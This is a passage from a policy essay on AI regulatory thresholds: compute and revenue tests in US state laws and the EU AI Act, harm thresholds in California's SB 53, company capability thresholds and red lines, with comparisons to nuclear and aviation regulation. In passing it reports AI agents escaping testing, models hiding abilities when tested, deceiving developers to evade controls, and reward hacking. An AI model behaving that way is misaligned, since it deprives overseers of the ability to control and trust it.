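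Other American lawmakers copied California. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, recounts that New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost test and covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. In March 2026, amendments replaced both provisions with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same numbers. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the law includes the revenue of affiliated companies and uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, would write the same definition into federal law. President Trump's 2026 order on voluntary testing sets no compute threshold, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that the order lets the director of the National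 Security Agency choose the models.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | none | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | provider can rebut; Commission can add smaller models | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for the strictest rules | state legislature, after a yearly reassessment |
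| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | same as California | state legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | same as California | state legislature |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10^26 | same as California | Congress |

### A first filter

Heim and Koessler are the best-known defenders of compute thresholds, yet they call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute reduces a model's errors in predicting text. A model that makes fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model tends to pose more risk. Each link is imperfect, so the connection between compute and risk is weaker than any single link.

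Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on practical grounds. A company can estimate training compute before training starts, early enough to secure its computers before there is a model to steal. Outsiders such as cloud providers can verify the amount without seeing how the model works. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the rules will generally end up with a worse model. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million.

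Under this proposal, the threshold would only identify which models deserve a closer look. Tests would then determine which safeguards a model needs, and a company whose model turned out to be harmless could drop any precautions it had already taken. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

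Other measures are closer to what regulators care about but come later or are easier to manipulate. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained, and a company can then choose tests that its model will fail so that the law won't cover it. The number of users is unknown until release. Some critics would drop compute thresholds and measure dangerous abilities directly, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that this would require expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups couldn't afford.

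This defence works best when crossing the threshold leads only to notification and testing. It is weaker when a law imposes costly duties whatever the tests find, as Illinois does with its audit requirement. Heim and Koessler accept heavier duties if the threshold is so high that only a few rich companies reach it. The revenue test helps the state laws meet that condition.

### Capable models below the threshold

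Hooker mainly argues that compute is becoming a worse guide to ability. Her examples include Aya 23 8B, which easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% of the parameters. Part of the contrast comes from comparing parameters instead of compute. By the formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much compute as a 180-billion-parameter model trained on about 670 billion tokens.

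The trend is still real, because better data and methods let developers get the same ability from less compute. Suppose the compute needed for some dangerous ability halves every year, and the ability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. After one year, a developer could build a model with that ability using compute equal to the American threshold, and after a little over four years, the European one. From then on, new models with the ability could fall below both thresholds.

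Through distillation, a small model can inherit much of a large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. Maldonado complains that two models with identical abilities may therefore face different rules. New York's original law covered some distilled models, but the amendments removed that coverage. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the EU's guidelines treat a smaller variant of a general-purpose model as general-purpose too, but that status alone doesn't put it in the systemic-risk category.

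Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, suggest treating distilled models differently depending on the rule. A developer shouldn't have to file the same paperwork for every similar model, but a rule against a particular use may have to cover distilled versions to be effective. That seems sensible, because if a company blocks hacking requests on its largest model and somebody distils an unguarded copy, the block doesn't stop people from using the copy to hack.

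Compute thresholds also don't count the computation a model performs when somebody uses it. Many recent models get better answers by reasoning for longer or making several attempts. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the AI Act, the 2023 order and Britain's voluntary code all leave this computation out. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in another that uses more computation on each question.

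Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow a safety margin of about a factor of ten, citing estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. This margin wouldn't cover Ansari's hundredfold gap, although that figure is illustrative, not measured. Arnold and Bernardo's better reply is that when two models use the same amount of computation per question, the one with more training tends to do better. The most capable model at any given time will therefore probably still be above the threshold, even if many capable models are below it.

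How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for, a question Erben and colleagues put to the EU. If regulators want to examine new abilities when they first appear, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If they want to cover every model with a given ability, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient, so a single number can't do both. Hooker's evidence is a strong objection to using compute for the second purpose but a fairly weak one for the first.

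### Harms that need little compute

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a briefing from the AI company whose research lab Hooker then led, makes the broader objection that models below both thresholds, as nearly all then were, could already spread misinformation and reproduce bias. Cohere feared that companies' safety teams would neglect these problems to deal with hypothetical ones. It compared judging a model by its compute to judging electricity by its wattage, since a refrigerator and a dangling live wire can have the same wattage.

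The Dutch tax agency looked for benefits fraud with a simple algorithm that considered personal details such as dual nationality and income. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes the results, which included unjust debt collection, separated families and suicides. The algorithm needed only modest computing power, so no plausible compute threshold would have covered it.

But defenders of compute thresholds don't propose them for this kind of harm. Heim and Koessler say that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute, and Transformer considers thresholds poorly suited to racial bias or non-consensual sexual images. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and public services, and Colorado's statute on automated decisions also regulates how people use a system. The Dutch case is a decisive objection to having only a frontier law, but it isn't a reason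 to move the threshold in a frontier law that exists alongside other laws.

### A threshold that covers more models every year

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, by the policy writer Dean Ball, points out that compute is an expense. The Dodd-Frank Act sets rules for American banks according to how much capital they hold, and banks generally want to grow. AI developers, by contrast, want to get the same result with less compute, and a threshold gives them another reason to. So far, though, the leading companies have mostly used their efficiency gains to build larger models. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024.

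Ball also thinks that both raising a threshold and leaving it fixed cause problems. If regulators keep raising it, the law will cover only the largest companies, which in his view already take safety seriously, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If regulators leave it alone, the law will eventually cover much of the industry. The escaped agents of 2026 came from some of the largest developers, which badly weakens his claim about large companies, but his prediction about a fixed threshold looks much stronger.

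*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26. Maldonado cites Epoch AI's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, nearly doubling each year. Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 and concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch AI is right, even the higher threshold would cover more than 20 models by 2027.

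Heim and Koessler expected this and said that regulators would have to update the number. Their defence depends on those updates, and regulators' record is poor. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged it to do so, but that it had not committed to a change. California requires only a yearly reassessment.

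A threshold could also move automatically. Hooker would tie it to a percentile of the models released each year, using several measures of performance as well as compute. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Either method would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer planning a model couldn't be sure whether the law would apply. A model could also drop out of the law because newer models were larger, while remaining just as dangerous.

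Maldonado would ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by their abilities and keep the definition current. This definition would track the danger more closely. But someone would still have to decide which models to test for those abilities, and compute is the obvious way to choose.

Arnold and Bernardo expect legislators to resist letting officials set the threshold, because officials might stretch a law about extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots. They suggest reviewing the threshold at predictable intervals so that companies can plan ahead. They also suggest a clause that limits any update to, for example, the most advanced models, so that the legislature keeps control of the law's purpose.

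### Regulating by company

The number of companies covered may grow more slowly than the number of models above the threshold, because a large developer may release several models a year. The revenue test further limits how many companies face the strictest rules. Under the state laws, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its revenue then determines whether the strictest rules apply. Revenue alone doesn't bring a company under these laws, so a supermarket chain with billions in sales isn't covered unless it trains such a model.

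Revenue indicates fairly well which companies can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it sold anything. It would be a frontier developer but exempt from the strictest rules. The Illinois law also creates a delay because it uses the previous year's revenue. A company that first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer only in 2028, and at the recent pace of progress its models could change a great deal in between.

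A law could drop the compute test and regulate companies by their size or spending on AI research. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute because the unusual risks come from the models, and the companies that make them vary widely. But when models escaped from testing in 2026, the harm depended on how well each company contained and monitored them as well as on what they could do, which weakens that argument. A rule for the whole company could cover those practices, along with distilled models and models it never releases. It would also be harder to avoid, since few companies would give up revenue to avoid an audit.

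The EU could also count a model's users. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* summarises a Joint Research Centre study that proposes using this number, called *reach*, as a sign of systemic risk. Reach suits harms such as a chatbot manipulating children, where the damage grows with the number of children who use it. It would help little against a biological attack, which might need only one user.

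Which companies the rules should cover is still an open question in practice. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the choices California faces as it puts SB 53 into effect.

### Will the next harm come from the largest models?

Any compute threshold rests on the assumption that dangerous abilities appear first in the most heavily trained general-purpose models. Transformer calls these dangers "anticipated" risks, meaning they come from abilities that models lack today but may soon have. They come slightly earlier than the next credible harms, which count as credible only once somebody has demonstrated the ability. A compute threshold is most useful in that earlier period, when regulators don't yet know what to test for and need to know which models to examine.

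For hacking, the assumption has held up fairly well, since OpenAI's newest models were the first to solve the UK's hardest test. But attackers may do the damage with a later open-weight model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a criminal who modifies a downloaded model is not a frontier developer. The threshold can give defenders early warning of an ability, but it does much less to stop attackers.

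Conventional terrorism doesn't fit the assumption well. Boko Haram's use of chatbots is one of the best-documented credible harms, and by former members' accounts it began in 2023, when no model had passed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's lower threshold might have covered some of the models the group used, if its rules had been in force.

Compute thresholds also suit biological tools poorly. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools, such as programs that predict the shapes of proteins, need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. The 2023 order had a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the three state laws define frontier models only by the 10^26 threshold. Restoring the lower threshold might not help much. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute is a good guide to what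 these tools can do, because the quality of the data matters more, and a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many laboratories. A legislature worried about biological tools could restrict the most sensitive data or require DNA screening instead of relying on compute.

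## How much harm or risk a rule tolerates

A coverage threshold determines who has to follow a law. Lawmakers, regulators and companies also have to decide how much danger calls for a response, and they use three kinds of threshold for that.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | the damage done | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage (California's SB 53) |
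| Capability | what a model can do in tests | a model that could make a major cyberattack at least ten times cheaper (Google) |
| Risk | the probability of a harm of a given severity | less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a reactor's core is damaged (US nuclear regulator) |

A risk threshold combines the probability of damage with its size. A harm threshold leaves out probability, and a capability threshold leaves out both. A risk threshold is therefore the closest to what people want to limit, but also the hardest to apply to AI.

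### California's harm thresholds

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) set the threshold for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at "mass casualties" or "at least five hundred million dollars" of damage. The same threshold applied to crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, only mass casualties counted. The bill did not specify a number for mass casualties, and it would have raised the dollar amount with inflation every year.

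SB 53 is more exact about people and more lenient about money. In the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

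- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight";
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators gave few reasons for their figures. The $500 million figure was already in SB 1047 in March 2024, and California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis from April, lists it without explanation. SB 53 originally set its threshold at 100 people. New York's bill had a similar threshold in July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). That month a California Assembly committee proposed cutting SB 53's threshold to 50. The staff analysis for the hearing, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), explains the other main amendments but gives no reason for this one. It defends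 the threshold only by saying that a high one captures "only the most dire situations", and that comment described the 100-person version.

In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill again and used marginal risk to justify the list of dangerous behaviours. Its staff argued that each behaviour would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. They still gave no reason for setting the thresholds at 50 people or $1 billion.

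Setting the thresholds at 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage implies that each death or injury is as bad as $20 million in damage. The earlier threshold of 100 people implied $10 million. Nothing suggests that legislators chose either value deliberately. The definition also doesn't combine the two kinds of harm, so an incident that killed 50 people and did $999 million in damage would fall just short of it.

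An unexplained figure matters less in SB 53 than it would have in SB 1047, where it would have helped determine whether a company could lawfully release a model. In SB 53, it mainly determines which dangers a company has to assess, write about and report.

The list of behaviours excludes more than the figures do. If a terrorist used a chatbot to plan a conventional bombing that killed 60 people, the attack would pass the threshold for deaths but match nothing on the list. A billion-dollar cyberattack generally counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal closely supervised the model could fall outside the definition however much damage it did. The July version had covered models that "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". AI-assisted bombings and cyberattacks are among the credible next harms with the strongest support, but lowering the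 figures would not bring these cases under the law.

California's yearly review is unlikely to fix this. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers, but the Act does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Fifty deaths at once or one at a time

Suppose that AI agents acting without supervision could cause either of two harms next year. One is a cyberattack that shuts down a region's hospitals, which has a 1% chance of happening and would kill 5,000 people. The other is fifty unrelated cyberattacks, which are certain to happen and will kill one patient each.

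One large attack: 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 expected deaths

Fifty small attacks: 50 × 1 = 50 expected deaths

Only the large attack can meet SB 53's definition, and only if a 1% chance counts as "foreseeable and material". The Act sets no minimum probability. Each small attack falls far below the threshold, and the definition does not allow their harms to be added together. Financial losses can't be combined either, so a thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would cost $2 billion, but none would count as catastrophic.

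Earlier drafts were broader, as the wording of successive versions shows.

| Version | People | Damage | What counts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "mass casualties" | $500 million | for cyberattacks, one incident or "multiple related incidents" |
| SB 1047, final | "mass casualties" | $500 million, rising with inflation | for cyberattacks, one attack or a "series" |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | more than 100 | more than $1 billion | "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
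| SB 53, as enacted | more than 50 | more than $1 billion | "a single incident" |

The June 2024 wording comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). Any of the three earlier versions could have covered a gang that attacked fifty hospitals in one campaign, if the total harm was large enough, but they probably would not have covered fifty unrelated attacks. The enacted law's definitions don't settle whether a campaign is one incident, so lawyers could still argue that it is.

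The committee's remark about dire situations is a reason for requiring a large total, but it doesn't explain why the whole total has to come from one event. A better defence of the one-event requirement is that people can learn from small incidents. After the third or fourth death, courts and regulators can investigate and the legislature can pass another law, whereas a single attack that kills 5,000 people gives them no such warning.

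A single-incident rule is also easier to apply. To add up deaths across many customers, a company would have to decide which deaths were related, what period to count, and how much its model contributed to each. Other laws also cover smaller harms, since Californians are generally liable for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

This defence works only if somebody notices the pattern. Fifty hospitals might each record an ordinary computer failure, and nobody would learn that AI agents had caused them all. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring developers to report a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury. The July version of the bill would also have covered financial damage. In September the committee's staff listed the narrower reporting rules among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

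This change affects the kind of escape that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Under the enacted wording, an agent that breaks into another company's computers without physically hurting anyone has not caused a reportable loss of control. The developer might still have to report it if the agent deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A legislature could keep the single-incident definition for companies' safety plans and still require a regular count of smaller incidents, which would provide the evidence the learning argument depends on.

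Company safety policies can have the same problem. The first version of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage "directly caused by an AI model". In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examines that version and points out that several models could each stay below a threshold but exceed it together. An attacker might combine models that had each passed their safety tests. The definition also leaves out harm that builds up through long chains of indirect causes. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, but doubts that the results would carry over to the real world well enough for simulation to be the only safeguard.

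### From a test result to a safeguard

Companies can't wait for a harm threshold to be crossed, since by then people are dead. They act earlier by using capability thresholds as the triggers in their if-then commitments. The process usually goes like this:

1. The developer describes how somebody could use a model to cause severe harm, or how the model could cause it unaided. This description is a *threat model*.
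2. It decides which ability would make that harm much more likely, and sets the threshold there.
3. It tests each new model, often against a lower warning level as well.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, limiting who can use it, or protecting its weights from theft.
5. It decides whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or continue developing it.

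In 2025 Google set a "critical capability level" at which a model could significantly help with high-impact cyberattacks and cut the resources they need by "an order of magnitude or more". Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach that level, but it passed Google's early warning threshold. Google said a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so the warning gave it time to prepare safeguards.

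OpenAI described a similar position on biology in April 2025, when it released its o3 and o4-mini models. Several tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that gave that help would cross OpenAI's "high" risk threshold, and the company expected its models to cross it soon.

Anthropic's original policy grouped models into *AI Safety Levels*, with stricter security and deployment rules at each higher level. A test result could move a model to a new level and so change the safeguards it required. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included some commitment to pause if a model crossed a threshold and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place.

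Kasirzadeh treats Anthropic's levels as a measurement. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so the company infers it from test scores and other signs. A good measurement has to be valid, meaning that a higher level indicates more risk, and reliable, meaning that different evaluators would put the same model at the same level. Kasirzadeh found reasons to doubt both. The higher levels were open-ended, the numerical thresholds lacked a rigorous justification, and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can miss dangers. The policy also did too little to hold the developer accountable for putting a dangerous model at too low a level.

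That critique concerns a 2023 policy, and some of the details are out of date. But the problem with testing has become more serious because some models can now recognise a test. A model that hides an ability during testing can be rated below a threshold it has already crossed.

*Red lines* are stricter than ordinary capability thresholds. Schuett and colleagues define them as abilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds. In March 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed five. Under these, no AI system should

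- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

The models that took over the UK's hardened test network in December 2026 seem very close to the red line on cyberattacks, if not over it. A company that took the red line literally would have to withdraw such a model, whereas an ordinary capability threshold would let it add safeguards and continue. Red lines therefore suit people who think safeguards will eventually fail, but if the safeguards would have worked, the company loses much more by withdrawing the model than by adding them.

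SB 53 leaves the choice of capability thresholds to the companies. A large developer must publish its approach to setting them and follow its own framework. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. In July 2025 the bill's author agreed that developers should also report when a model first reached one of their thresholds. The list of reportable incidents in the enacted law doesn't include this, though developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model.

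### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Other dangerous industries use risk thresholds. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the International Center for Future Generations, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies have to show that their products meet the standard, and inspectors then check repeatedly. But the report found that AI companies mostly governed themselves.

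The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires operators to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The limit for a large release of radiation is stricter, at 1 in a million, because a damaged core does much less harm if the radiation stays inside the building. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000.

These numbers sound tiny, but they apply to every reactor in every year. Suppose a country runs 100 reactors for 50 years, and each one is exactly at the limit. That is 5,000 reactor-years, so the chance of at least one accident is:

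- core damage, US limit: 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^5,000 ≈ 39%
- core damage, French limit: 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5,000 ≈ 5%
- large release, US limit: 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000 ≈ 0.5%

The choice of unit would matter just as much for an AI risk threshold. A limit per model would allow total risk to grow as companies released more models, while a limit for the whole industry would have to be divided among competitors.

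Engineers can estimate such small probabilities without observing thousands of meltdowns because they can break an accident into parts. If a pump fails once in every 100 times operators need it, and its backup fails equally often for unrelated reasons, both will fail together about once in 10,000 times. But the calculation is badly wrong if one flood can disable both pumps.

Aviation regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, explains in its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that regulators could do this because they had plenty of data and understood how aircraft fail. Price's aviation figure describes the industry's safety record, not a legal limit on aircraft design.

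Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. Operators must reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, meaning that any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. They must show this in a *safety case*, which lists the hazards, explains the precautions and justifies not reducing the risk further. The regulator judges each case individually.

Behrens and Özcan observe that several industries adopted risk thresholds late, often after a disaster. For example, the United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Supporters of worst-case planning would like AI risk thresholds to be in place before a disaster happens.

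### Why AI developers don't use risk limits

The Forum accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to harm in society, but argues that AI developers can't yet use them reliably because there is little historical data, models may fail in new ways, and the damage depends on how people and institutions respond. Capability thresholds are easier to measure and are now the most common kind in company frameworks. The Forum calls them a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds.

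Schuett and colleagues summarise two ways to use a risk threshold that Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024. A company can use it directly, by estimating a model's risk and comparing the estimate with the threshold before release. Or it can work out which abilities would push the risk above the threshold, and use those as its capability thresholds.

Even working backwards is hard, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose society will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people, and that ten people try each year. Each attacker's chance of success must then stay below about 1 in 100,000. The company should set its capability threshold where a model would raise a novice's chance above that.

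A *human uplift study*, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model, can't practically measure a chance of success as small as 1 in 100,000. If nobody succeeds in a study of *n* people, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true chance is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 participants, and no ethics board would allow them to attempt the task.

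The company could break the attack into steps, as nuclear engineers do with accidents. Say the attack takes five steps and a novice has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If a model doubles the chance at every step, the total becomes 0.2^5, or 32 in 100,000, which is 32 times the limit. Small errors in measuring each step would produce a large error in the result. The steps also probably aren't independent, since someone who can finish one is more likely to finish the next.

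The developers' explanation is credible, but it is also convenient for them, because a company that sets no limit can't be accused of exceeding one. Every release already involves accepting some risk, and not stating how much only makes it harder for outsiders to object. A regulator could follow the British nuclear approach and require a written safety case for a model long before anyone could calculate its risk to the nearest power of ten.

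Meta's 2025 framework uses an approach between a capability threshold and a risk threshold. It starts with outcomes Meta considers intolerable and describes scenarios that could lead to them. Testers then examine whether a model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios. This keeps the tests close to real harms, but they cover only the scenarios Meta thought of.

### Who should set the thresholds

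Schuett and colleagues asked experts these questions in September and October 2024. The team came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (an average score of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also worried that companies would play down risks to stay below a limit (1.44). They wanted several kinds of threshold for different purposes and opposed a single limit on unacceptable risk (−0.67).

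Participants were divided on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release. Their average response was exactly 0, mainly because they didn't trust current estimates of risk. They disagreed most about whether any threshold should depend on training compute. They also disagreed about whether crossing a capability threshold should pause development, and whether open-weight models need separate thresholds.

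People in the private sector were more sceptical of some outside controls. Their average score for notifying an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold was 0.5, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They were roughly neutral about deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds (−0.08), which the others supported (0.70).

The answers about who should set thresholds were clearer.

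| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and that the survey's wording may have suggested they were. The survey also took place well before the escapes and cyber results of 2026, which may have changed some minds about pausing development.

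Even so, California chose the option that these experts liked least. Its legislature set the harm threshold, but each company sets its own capability thresholds, which determine when safeguards begin. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus among states that companies should be required to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker one for letting a company decide how much danger other people should accept.

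In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the proposal would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, stop states from making their own, and strengthen the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If Congress copied California's approach unchanged, company-set thresholds would apply nationwide, and no state could set stricter ones. A stronger federal centre would change this only if it could reject thresholds that were too lax.

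The nuclear industry's division of labour seems better. Elected legislators, or an agency answerable to them, should decide how many deaths to tolerate and at what odds, because that is a question of values on which AI engineers have no special authority. An expert body should then do the technical work of finding which test results correspond to that limit, using evidence from the companies and outside checks on their tests. People don't need to understand a model to have a view on how many deaths are too many. Some of the survey's participants warned that members of the public often lack the knowledge to contribute much, which is a fair concern about designing tests.

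Legislators would have to do better than they did with SB 53, since a public body can choose a number as arbitrarily as a company can. They could start by publishing their reasons for the number. If California had explained why it set the threshold at 50 people, a later legislature could judge whether the same reasons applied to 50 people who died separately.

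## Whether short- and long-term risks need the same institutions

An expert body that works out which test results correspond to an acceptable risk needs staff, money and legal powers. A legislature would find it easier to pay for these if the same body, or at least the same kinds of rule, could also deal with chatbots that harm children. Several writers have tried to reconcile the two camps along these lines, but they don't all claim the same thing. There are three claims to keep apart, from weakest to strongest:

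- *shared instruments*: the same kinds of rule, such as audits and incident reports, are useful against both short-term and long-term risks;
- *shared bodies*: the same regulators can apply those rules to both;
- *sufficiency*: measures against short-term harms are enough to deal with long-term risks too.

Short- and long-term AI risks could need the same policy instruments without needing the same institutions. Restaurants and bridges both need inspection, for example, but different inspectors check them. A legislature would care most about whether measures against near-term harms would also be enough to prevent the worst case, because if they were, it would not need a law about catastrophe.

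### Who claims what

Baum argues for using the same policy instruments for short- and long-term risks and, to a modest extent, the same institutions. Near-term AI policy has already led legal scholars to learn how the technology works, and it creates government jobs for people who understand it. Both would still be useful when much more advanced systems arrive. Baum also thinks some measures could survive big changes in the technology if legislators worded them generally. One example is a duty to choose the design that benefits society more, though this would last mainly because it is so vague.

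Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, look for measures that both camps could support for different reasons. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an *incompletely theorized agreement*, which people make when they urgently need to act together but can't settle their underlying disagreement. Governments did this when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas suggest four subjects for such agreements: norms for research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets the authorities watch or steer citizens. One legislator might want to restrict that last technology because of surveillance today, and another because a future regime could use it to entrench its values permanently.

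They also describe how such an agreement can go wrong. It may collapse when the technology changes, because nobody has specified its limits, or it may cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. People may also agree only on a slogan such as "responsible development", when a regulator needs something definite, such as a certificate that depends on named tests. That last problem is common in this debate, where both camps can easily support "audits" if nobody says what the auditor should look for.

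Brauner and Chan propose four measures against both kinds of risk: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more funding for safety research. They also accept shared institutions, with a standards body writing guidelines and national agencies enforcing them. But they concede that work on present harms "sometimes differs" from work on extinction risk.

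In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin call for oversight at every stage, from design to the changes developers make after release. They argue that many rules against short-term harms are "important first steps" towards regulating advanced AI, though the phrase implies that other rules must follow. They say lawmakers could later amend the early rules instead of starting again.

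Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, would have short- and long-term risks share a decision-making process more than a set of rules. They recommend ordinary risk management, in which an organisation plots every risk by likelihood and impact, then decides whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. In their example, one executive of a chemical company worries about spills and another about the business's long-term survival. A competent management team plans for both, but with different measures.

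| | Shared instruments | Shared bodies | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum | for some measures | in part, because skills carry over | not claimed |
| Stix and Maas | in selected areas | not claimed | not claimed |
| Brauner and Chan | yes, with exceptions | yes | not claimed |
| Tokson and colleagues | yes, for many rules | largely, by amending the same laws | not claimed |
| Sætra and Danaher | only in part | yes, for weighing risks | not claimed |

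None of the main attempts at reconciliation defends sufficiency, although it is the easiest of the three claims to read into them. The weaker claims depend on whether the two kinds of risk have the same causes, whether regulators' skills carry over from one to the other, and whether small harms lead to large ones.

### Shared causes

Brauner and Chan think short- and long-term harms from AI share two causes. Developers don't know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition pushes companies to release systems before checking them properly.

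Their example of unintended behaviour is a program that a health system used to allocate care. It was supposed to favour the patients with the greatest need, but it estimated need from the cost of each patient's past care. Less money had historically gone to Black patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were. According to the sceptics, the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026 had a similar cause, because training had rewarded cheating that went undetected. Both systems did well on a measure that differed from what people wanted.

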